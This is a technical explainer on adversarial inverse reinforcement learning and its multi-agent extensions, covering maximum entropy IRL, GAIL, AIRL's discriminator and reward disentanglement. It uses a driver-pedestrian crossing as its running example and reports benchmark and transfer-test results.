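# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its multi-agent extensions for modelling strategic human behaviour

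## What does it mean to infer a person's reward from their behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use a record of what someone did to infer what they were trying to achieve. They represent that goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Engineers have used IRL to reproduce driving styles in simulated cars and to learn which routes taxi drivers prefer. Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics while studying how people make choices over time.

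Suppose a camera records a driver and a pedestrian reaching a crossing at the same time. The car slows, the pedestrian hesitates and then crosses, and the car drives on. The recording shows their positions and speeds, but not what they wanted. The driver may have slowed out of concern for the pedestrian, for fear of a fine, or because the pedestrian looked likely to step out regardless. The pedestrian could have hesitated out of caution or because they misjudged what the driver would do. These explanations all fit the recording, but they imply different behaviour if the town removed the road markings. To choose among them, an analyst needs assumptions about how preferences lead to actions, and much of the theory of IRL concerns those assumptions.

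### One decision-maker, then several

The standard model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking gently. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and transition along the way (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

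The agent's aim is to collect reward over time. Its discounted return is

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward function and γ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third of the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for such a policy. IRL runs the other way: it starts from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or program to learn from, and searches for the reward.

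A Markov game can model the crossing, where two people act and each wants something. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses a definition in which every agent has its own set of actions, the next state depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent has a separate reward that may depend on what the others do. We therefore have to infer two reward functions from one recording of the crossing.

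An analyst could avoid modelling the game by treating the pedestrian as part of the driver's environment, with the pedestrian's habits included in the transition dynamics. Chess programs can do this. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the next position in chess depends on the opponent's reply, which a learning program can experience without modelling it. This approach works as long as the other party's habits stay the same. If drivers became more aggressive, pedestrians would presumably adjust, and the dynamics in the driver's model would then be wrong. In a Markov game, each agent's best policy depends on everyone else's, so "optimal" has no settled meaning until the analyst picks a solution concept, a rule such as Nash equilibrium that defines which joint behaviour counts as rational.

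### Copying what people do, or inferring what they want

A more direct way to use the recording is to copy the behaviour in it. Imitation learning aims to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, with or without a reward. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which a programmer fits a model that predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. The programmer need not assume that the actions served any purpose.

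*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, recommends cloning where the model will encounter states close to those in its data. Elsewhere, a single error can lead the model into a state the data do not cover, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors can compound along the trajectory. One remedy is to have the expert label the states the model strays into, but this isn't possible with an old dataset whose travellers can no longer be questioned.

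Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same complaint about driving, where retracing an expert's path down a motorway fails because the traffic is different each time. They also compared copying with estimating rewards in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. One program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than a program that estimated one reward weight for each region, because it had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells rather than 64 weights.

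A reward is most useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation. Records of what Danes bought under the high tax do not directly show what they would buy under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the existing tax, then held those preferences fixed and recomputed the market under other tax rates. Similarly, if the town widens the road at the crossing, a copied policy does not cover the new situation, but a reward that weighs delay against danger still applies, and the analyst can use it to solve for the best policy under the new dynamics.

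This works only if the reward captures a stable preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward may instead reflect congestion, the opportunities available in one particular city, or sensor faults. Rawat and Rust also grant that purely descriptive models can predict some changes if past data contain enough relevant variation. An inferred reward is therefore useful mainly for predictions outside the range of the data, where those data cannot be used to check it.

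### Many rewards, many policies

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, and found that many do. A reward of zero everywhere always does. If nothing matters to a driver, braking and not braking are equally good, so whatever the driver does is optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the same policies optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable way to break the tie, but the demonstrator may have a different reward.

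More data of the same kind would not help, because the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer observe that rescaling the reward never changes the best policy, and neither does reward shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state, so long as the environment stays the same. Other candidate rewards do imply different behaviour, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. For example, a driver filmed only in daylight might have any of several attitudes to an empty crossing at night.

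*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) separately lists the reverse ambiguity, that many policies can be optimal for one reward. If passing a parked van on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right, the reward does not determine how often a driver does each. An analyst can compare rewards by how well they predict a recording only if each reward implies definite probabilities.

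Abbeel and Ng worked around both problems. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as the lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If a learner matches the expert's totals closely, it must score almost as well as the expert under the true weights, even if nobody ever finds out what those weights are.

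Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator experiment suggests that such weights can still be informative. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any in the way. The collision feature averaged 0.06 in both demonstrations, so a count of crashes could not have distinguished them. Yet for the swerving style, the weight on collisions was the largest of the six that Abbeel and Ng report, while for the middle-lane style it was about a hundredth of the weight on the middle lane. They stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

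### Maximum entropy, a theory of error

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the problem of many policies by giving every trajectory a probability. Plenty of distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrator's average features. Ziebart and colleagues took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond what the features require. It has a simple form:

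P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and three extra units make it about 20 times as likely. Each reward now implies exactly one pattern of behaviour. The all-zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it would make every trajectory equally likely, whereas some drivers nearly always stop for pedestrians.

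Inference then uses maximum likelihood to find the reward weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The calculation compares the average features in the recordings with the averages predicted under the current weights. If real drivers brake hard less often than predicted, the weight on hard braking goes down, and the adjustment continues until the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks, with a map of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival IRL model gave 77.7%. So most of the gain came from learning drivers' preferences, and little came from the maximum entropy form.

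The formula is exact only where each action has a single certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent who can take a safe path to a goal or try a shortcut that, half the time, ends in a state with a reward of −100. If one just multiplies the formula by the probabilities of the outcomes, the model can favour the shortcut, as though the agent could pay a small fee to be lucky. A driver approaching a pedestrian is in a similar position, since the driver does not get to choose whether the pedestrian steps out. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids the mistake by applying the randomness to actions alone:

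π(a|s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the same noisy policy, plus a bonus for keeping later choices random. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. At zero the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. Yu and colleagues, like many others, set λ to 1. This loses no generality because doubling λ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. For the same reason, an observer cannot tell from recorded behaviour whether an agent has strong preferences or chooses carefully.

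This model makes fairly specific assumptions about human error. It assumes that people deviate from their best action at random, independently at each moment, and that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. A driver who misses a pedestrian because of low sun violates all these assumptions. The camera records a car that did not slow, and unless the state includes the glare, the fitted model can treat the event only as a random error or as evidence of a smaller penalty for hitting people. Habits and misjudged speeds cause the same problem, since any error that recurs in a consistent direction will look like a preference.

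Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the randomness to what the observer cannot see, rather than to error. In this account, the person always takes the best action, and choices look random only because some of the passing influences on them are hidden from the observer. If those influences follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities match the formula above. The IRL literature tends instead to assume a direct preference for randomising, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should have one. Choice data cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same choices. The distinction still matters for interpretation, since an action that looks like a mistake may not be one, as when a driver brakes for something the camera missed.

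Many different rewards can still explain the same policy. Rawat and Rust show this by taking any observed policy π and defining the reward of each action as the logarithm of its probability, log π(a|s). When λ is 1, the value of every state is log 1, or zero, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The future therefore has no effect on the calculation, and the formula returns π exactly. This reward fits anybody's behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the copied policy and is no more useful at a widened crossing. Yu and colleagues write in passing that maximum entropy resolves the ambiguity among rewards, but that claim is too strong. Fu and colleagues say only that it resolves the ambiguity among policies.

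### Training by contest

Z is also hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues could calculate it on a road map by working backwards from the destination, but summing over all possible trajectories is infeasible when positions and speeds are continuous and the dynamics are unknown. Adversarial training avoids this sum by learning from sampled trajectories. It comes from generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial images and other data, in which two models train against each other. A generator produces imitations, and a discriminator, which is an ordinary classifier, learns to tell them from real examples. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. As the classifier improves, it gives the generator a sharper signal of where its output falls short, and ideally training ends when the classifier can do no better than chance.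 When this method is applied to behaviour, a policy replaces the generator and recorded trajectories replace the real examples. However, an ordinary classifier that can do no better than chance gives the same output for every state and action, so Fu and colleagues had to build theirs differently to recover a reward from it.

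## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning work?

Like maximum entropy IRL, AIRL fits a reward by maximum likelihood, but it uses a classifier and a simulator instead of the sum Z.

### A sum over every possible trajectory

Let r_θ be a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Under the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of a recorded trajectory is its total reward minus log Z, plus terms for the dynamics that do not depend on θ. A program improves the fit by changing θ in the direction that raises the average log-probability of the recordings. That direction is the gradient

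∇J(θ) = E_data[Σ ∇r_θ(s, a)] − E_model[Σ ∇r_θ(s, a)]

where each sum runs over the steps of a trajectory. E_data is an average over the recordings, and E_model is an average over the trajectories that the model predicts under the current reward. The model average comes from log Z, because raising the reward of a trajectory raises log Z in proportion to how probable the model makes that trajectory. Each update therefore raises the reward of what real drivers do and lowers the reward of what the model's drivers do. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the feature matching that Ziebart and colleagues used.

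The data average is easy to compute from the recordings, but the model average is hard because there are so many possible trajectories. A driver who chooses among five actions every second has about 95 trillion possible action sequences over 20 seconds. Ziebart and colleagues' backward calculation avoids listing them, but it needs the transition probabilities. Without those, a program cannot determine which trajectories are possible. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing Z amounts to solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the program would have to solve it again after every change to θ.

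### From sampling to classification

A program can instead estimate Z from a sample of M trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces trajectory τ. Dividing by q, a method called importance sampling, corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory, so one that appears ten times too often counts a tenth as much. This works badly if the policy rarely produces high-reward trajectories, because a few rare samples then dominate the estimate. The ideal policy would produce trajectories in proportion to exp(R), but the program cannot yet sample from that distribution.

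Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approached the ideal sampler gradually. Their method updates the reward using the samples collected so far, improves the sampling policy a little with reinforcement learning on the new reward, and repeats. (The paper uses cost, which is reward with the sign reversed.) They tested the method on a two-armed robot, which they taught by moving its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. The robot succeeded every time at placing a plate in a rack, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never did. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the new method succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier one 10%.

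However, those pouring results came from policies trained while the cost was still being adjusted for the new cup position. When the researchers kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. They concluded that the costs explained the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That suits a robot builder, but someone who wants to know what a driver or pedestrian values needs the learned cost.

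Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, then showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a generative adversarial network with an unusual discriminator. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

where p is the probability of the trajectory under the demonstrator and q its probability under the policy. A trajectory that is three times as likely to come from the demonstrator gets 0.75. A typical image generator cannot report how likely it was to produce a given picture, so its discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. A policy does report the probability of each action. The program can therefore fill in q and learn only p, for which Finn and colleagues used the maximum entropy formula, exp(R(τ))/Z. The unknown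 transition probabilities multiply p and q alike, so they cancel.

In this design, Z is another parameter that the classifier learns. Finn and colleagues proved that the value of Z that minimises the classification loss is the importance sampling estimate, and that at this value the classifier's gradient equals the maximum likelihood gradient. Training the classifier in the ordinary way therefore performs maximum entropy IRL.

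A policy can also be fitted directly to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, but Finn and colleagues argue that this fails differently from adversarial training when the policy is too simple for the data. Suppose drivers pass a parked van on either side, but the policy can only represent steering as a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood will centre the curve between the two groups, which sends the car into the van. An adversarially trained policy will tend to settle on one side. Its trajectories look realistic but are less varied than the real ones, which is a drawback if the aim is to predict how often people make each choice.

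Classifying whole trajectories also causes practical problems. The probability of a trajectory is a product over all its steps, so small differences multiply. If the model makes each action 10% more likely than the sampler does, the ratio of their trajectory probabilities is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. The discriminator also gets few examples, since a recording of 200 steps counts as only one. Fu and colleagues, who first implemented this design, found that the discriminator easily overfitted and gave the policy little useful guidance.

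### A discriminator that holds no reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the aim is only to reproduce behaviour. They studied a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. They proved that if the reward is unrestricted, running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the learned reward yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A program can therefore match occupancy measures directly, without learning a reward.

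Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains an ordinary classifier on single state-action pairs and rewards the policy for producing pairs that look like demonstrations. They compared it with three other methods on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator at controlling a simulated humanoid, where behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, which involved reaching for a target with a jointed arm, because it needed fewer demonstrations.

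The classifier is more useful during training than afterwards. In effect, it chooses which features of behaviour to match, which researchers had to do by hand in earlier methods. Rawat and Rust describe a 2023 result that relates adversarial training to the method of simulated moments, in which economists adjust a model until selected averages in its simulated data match those in the real data. With a logistic classifier and enough data, adversarial estimation becomes equivalent to the optimally weighted version of that method, so the classifier in effect picks the averages that best reveal the remaining differences between the simulated and real data.

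Once GAIL succeeds, the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's, so the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. That output contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted, so users of GAIL discard the classifier.

### AIRL's discriminator

Fu and colleagues combined the two designs. AIRL classifies single state-action pairs, as GAIL does, but it fills in the policy's known probabilities, as the whole-trajectory method does. Its basic discriminator is

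D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. The program learns f and takes π(a|s) from the current policy. Z no longer appears because f can take any value in any state, so it can absorb any constant needed.

The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is high for pairs that resemble the demonstrations. Since

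1 − D(s, a) = π(a|s) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

has the same denominator as D, the denominators cancel in the subtraction, leaving

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the entropy of its choices, so the policy maximises the total of f plus an entropy bonus. The noisy decision-maker in maximum causal entropy IRL has the same objective, with f as the reward and the rationality parameter λ set to 1. According to *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), the bonus keeps the policy exploring by penalising actions that already have a high probability.

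### One update at the crossing

Suppose a car is approaching the crossing and can either brake or keep its speed. In this state the current policy brakes with probability 0.3, and f for braking is −0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61,

D = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67

The discriminator thus estimates that a braking car is about twice as likely to have a real driver as a simulated one. The policy's reward for braking is −0.5 − log 0.3, or about 0.70. This positive reward tends to make braking more likely after the next policy update, although the update also depends on later rewards.

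The discriminator learns from the same examples. Training raises f in proportion to 1 − D (0.33) for each real driver who brakes, and lowers it in proportion to D (0.67) for each simulated driver who brakes. These changes balance if real drivers brake twice as often as simulated ones. If both groups reach this state equally often, f = −0.5 is about right for real drivers who brake 60% of the time.

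Now suppose that later updates raise the policy's braking probability to 0.6. D falls to about 0.50 and the policy's reward for braking falls to about 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to correct. But f is still −0.5. An ordinary classifier would have lost its information by this point, but AIRL's discriminator keeps it in f because D includes the policy's probability, π(a|s), as a separate term.

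Before training has finished, f also reflects how often real and simulated cars reach each state. If simulated cars reach this state half as often as real ones, the best value of f is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, for both braking and keeping speed. An analyst who stops training too early could mistake this increase for part of drivers' preferences.

### What f converges to

If training succeeds completely, the policy equals the demonstrator's policy π_E and D is 0.5 everywhere. D can only be 0.5 if exp f equals π, so

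f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s)

This quantity has another meaning if the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the value of a state as V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the available actions. The model's choice probabilities are exp Q divided by that same sum. Taking logarithms gives

log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

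The right-hand side, called the advantage, measures how good an action is compared with the value of being in that state. For drivers who brake 60% of the time, the advantage of braking is −0.51 and that of keeping speed is −0.92. The difference of 0.41 measures how strongly they prefer braking, taking into account the consequences they expect.

In its basic form, AIRL recovers the advantage, which Rawat and Rust used as their example of a reward that only restates the policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the advantage a heavily entangled reward, because it measures each action against what was best under the original dynamics. Their full method splits f into a reward term and a shaping term to try to separate what the demonstrator wants from how the environment works.

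The guarantee also depends on reaching the end of training. Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient points in the same direction as the maximum likelihood gradient, but only if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, f is already the advantage for some reward, and the policy is already optimal for that reward. The first condition would rarely hold at a crossing, and nothing ensures that f is an advantage at any point during training. They offer the result as an explanation of why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges.

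### What the training loop needs

After collecting demonstrations and starting from an arbitrary policy and discriminator, the program repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from these trajectories, which changes f.
3. Compute the reward f − log π for each simulated step.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

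The cycle has changed little since 2017. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same steps and the same form of discriminator.

The demonstrations must contain states and actions but need not include rewards. For drivers filmed from above, an analyst might use positions and speeds as the state and acceleration, calculated from successive frames, as the action. The analyst must also be able to compute the policy's probability of taking any action, because the discriminator formula uses it.

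The simulator is a heavier requirement. For three of their four imitation tasks, Fu and colleagues used 10,000 simulated steps for every policy update. At ten steps per second, that would be about 17 minutes of driving per update. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL, which uses the same training loop, needed about as much simulated experience as training the demonstrator from the true reward. Fu and colleagues' neural networks were tiny by current standards, with two layers each and 32 units per layer in the policy network.

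The simulator must also respond realistically to actions that nobody took in the recordings. Early in training, for example, the simulated driver may fail to slow down. If the simulator only replays the recorded pedestrian's movements, the pedestrian will walk into the car's path as though the car had braked, and the discriminator will learn from an encounter that would hardly ever happen. Multi-agent AIRL addresses this by training a policy and a discriminator for each player.

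Forgetting is one of several problems in the training loop that can distort the reward. The discriminator learns mainly from the latest policy's mistakes, so f can lose what it learned from earlier ones. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward might then make those early mistakes without penalty. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

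Another problem arises when episodes end at different times, for instance because each ends when the pedestrian reaches the far kerb. Gleave and Toyer warn that many programs implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. Whatever preferences the data contain, the simulated pedestrian then gets more total reward by finishing quickly if every earlier step has a negative reward, or by lingering if every step has a positive one. In one standard test, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop fairly competently from a constant positive reward that stops when it falls. A program can learn a separate reward for the finished state, but Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing methods.

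### How well it imitates

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and the whole-trajectory method on four simulated tasks. One was to balance a pendulum, and the other three were to move a four-legged "ant", a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a swimmer forward. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a program that had learned the task from its true reward. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

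| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole-trajectory method | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward term depends on state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL imitated the demonstrator about equally well. GAIL scored higher on the ant and AIRL on the half-cheetah, where it slightly outscored the demonstrator. Learning f therefore did not make imitation noticeably worse, contrary to Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward first is an indirect and slow way to imitate. But restricting the reward term to the state, which matters for recovering the true reward, halved AIRL's score on the half-cheetah.

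The whole-trajectory method worked only on the pendulum. On the swimmer it scored −10.6, barely better than the −11.5 of random actions. All the methods had the same number of samples, so the comparison supports the switch to single state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues compare these tests to grading a program on its own training data, because none of them changes the environment. A high score is evidence about the policy, but it would be just as high if f only restated that policy.

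Later researchers often found AIRL weaker at imitation. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists seven studies that reported poor imitation. It attributes part of the problem to discriminators that overfit, and improves the results by updating the policy several times for each discriminator update and by using a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better use of old data. It does not claim that the improved version beats newer imitation methods. AIRL's performance evidently depends a good deal on how the policy and discriminator are trained.

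The original benchmark also used demonstrations from programs trained to maximise a known reward. This suits the method, which assumes that demonstrators behave in roughly this way, but people may not. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They found that artificial demonstrations were a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial data may perform badly when the demonstrators are people.

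## When is the recovered reward the true one?

The basic form of AIRL converges to the advantage rather than the reward. The full method splits f into a reward term and a shaping term, and Fu and colleagues proved that this split recovers the true reward under strict conditions. Several of those conditions do not hold at a crossing.

### How a shaped reward goes wrong

The split builds on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state, and add its discounted change to a reward:

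r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. Along an infinite path, each later state's Φ is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. If the dynamics are unknown, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. An analyst therefore cannot tell from demonstrations in a single environment whether a learned reward is r or one of its many shaped versions.

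Suppose an agent lives in a corridor with two places, A on the left and B on the right. The true reward is zero everywhere, γ is 0.9, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 10. Walking from A to B then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and walking back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to −9 and the round trip earns nothing in total. Staying in B instead earns −1 on every step, which also adds up to −9 after discounting, and no plan gains anything from the shaping.

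But a program that learns one reward for each state-action pair can record the 9 as a reward for "right" in A. In the original corridor this is harmless, because "right" always leads to B. If a wall is then built between A and B, trying to go right leaves the agent in A but still earns 9 each time, for a discounted total of 90. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore push against the wall forever. The error comes from crediting an action with the value of the place it used to lead to. Computed from the actual next state, A, the shaping formula would give 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. A driver model could make the same error by learning a reward for hard braking on dry roads and then braking just as hard on ice.

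### AIRL's remedy

The full version of AIRL uses

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward estimate and h is a learned shaping function. Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot reward "right" in A more than "left". Any preference between actions has to come through h(s′), the value of where the action actually leads. After training, the analyst keeps g and discards h.

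The aim is to learn a disentangled reward. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of possible dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every one of those dynamics. Their first theorem applies when the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state. If the learned reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward in one environment, and that environment satisfies a decomposability condition, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

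Decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state.

Suppose, for example, that a piece on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square on every turn, never diagonally. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no chain links the two colours. A bonus for standing on white squares would then affect no decision, because the piece would alternate colours whatever it did. Demonstrations could not show whether such a bonus existed, but it would matter in a new game where the piece may stand still. If the original game had allowed standing still, a piece on a white square could have stayed there or moved to a black neighbour, which would have linked the colours.

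The second theorem is the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove it with a three-state example. From the start state, action a leads to a good state and action b to a bad one, and both lead back to the start. A learned reward of +1 for a and −1 for b produces the right behaviour. But if the destinations are swapped, the agent still chooses a and keeps visiting the bad state. Taken literally, the theorem is slightly too broad, since shaping computed from the actual next state is also safe under any dynamics. It actually rules out only rewards that depend on the action when the true reward does not.

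Exact recovery also requires deterministic dynamics, in which each action has one certain outcome. If training succeeds completely, f equals the advantage, which in this case is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Therefore

g(s) − h(s) + γh(s′) = r(s) − V(s) + γV(s′)

Decomposability lets us match the terms in s′ separately from the terms in s. Matching the s′ terms shows that h equals V up to a constant, and matching the s terms then shows that g equals r up to a constant. The constant in g matters only if episodes end at different times.

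The argument also requires the demonstrator to be optimal in the entropy-regularised sense, choosing actions with exactly the probabilities of the maximum causal entropy model. Rawat and Rust describe the split as only approximate when the dynamics are random or g may depend on actions. *Hybrid-AIRL* points out that, in practice, the program must also observe the actual next state, which many offline or partly hidden datasets do not supply, and therefore uses the unrestricted form.

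### What randomness does to the proof

Suppose a driver brakes gently and the pedestrian then either steps out or waits. If real and simulated pedestrians respond alike, the outcome doesn't help distinguish a real driver from a simulated one, so the ideal f is the same for both outcomes. But if one outcome is better for the driver, h(s′) differs between them, and no choice of g and h can match the ideal f exactly. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f here as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

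Randomness causes trouble for the first theorem as well. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. From the middle one, the agent moves to the left end, stays put or moves to the right end, each with probability one third, and it can never leave an end. The middle state links all three, so decomposability holds, yet AIRL cannot recover the reward. They propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy:

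rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

where I is the identity matrix. This holds when the agent eventually settles into a single set of states that it never leaves, and fails in the example because there are two such sets. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test the condition when the dynamics are unknown, but expect it to hold in most real settings.

The new condition is still not sufficient. An environment can satisfy both decomposability and the rank condition even when the agent's actions have no effect on the probability of each next state. All state-only rewards then produce the same behaviour, so the demonstrations carry no information about which one is true. Recovery requires different actions to lead to different outcomes, so that the demonstrator's choices reveal which outcomes they prefer.

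### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version that let g depend on actions recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random choice.

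In the second test, a point agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Much as in the corridor example, the action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

The third test changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. After learning a reward from a four-legged ant that ran forward, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, while a policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was useful but fell well short of the true one.

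In these continuous tasks, g was a linear function and h was a neural network. A linear g can fit few accidental patterns in the training data, which may have helped it transfer. However, the restriction halved AIRL's score on ordinary Half-Cheetah imitation. An analyst may therefore have to choose between the model that best fits the recorded behaviour and the one more likely to hold when conditions change.

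### When training falls short of the theory

The theorems assume that the discriminator has finished learning. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested how close AIRL comes to meeting this assumption when the state is an image. An Atari game has 28,224 inputs at each step, while a simulated humanoid has 376. A direct adaptation of AIRL scored zero on the racing game Enduro, the same as random play. With small training batches, the discriminator had memorised the eight demonstrations and tended to classify new recordings of the same demonstrator as fake.

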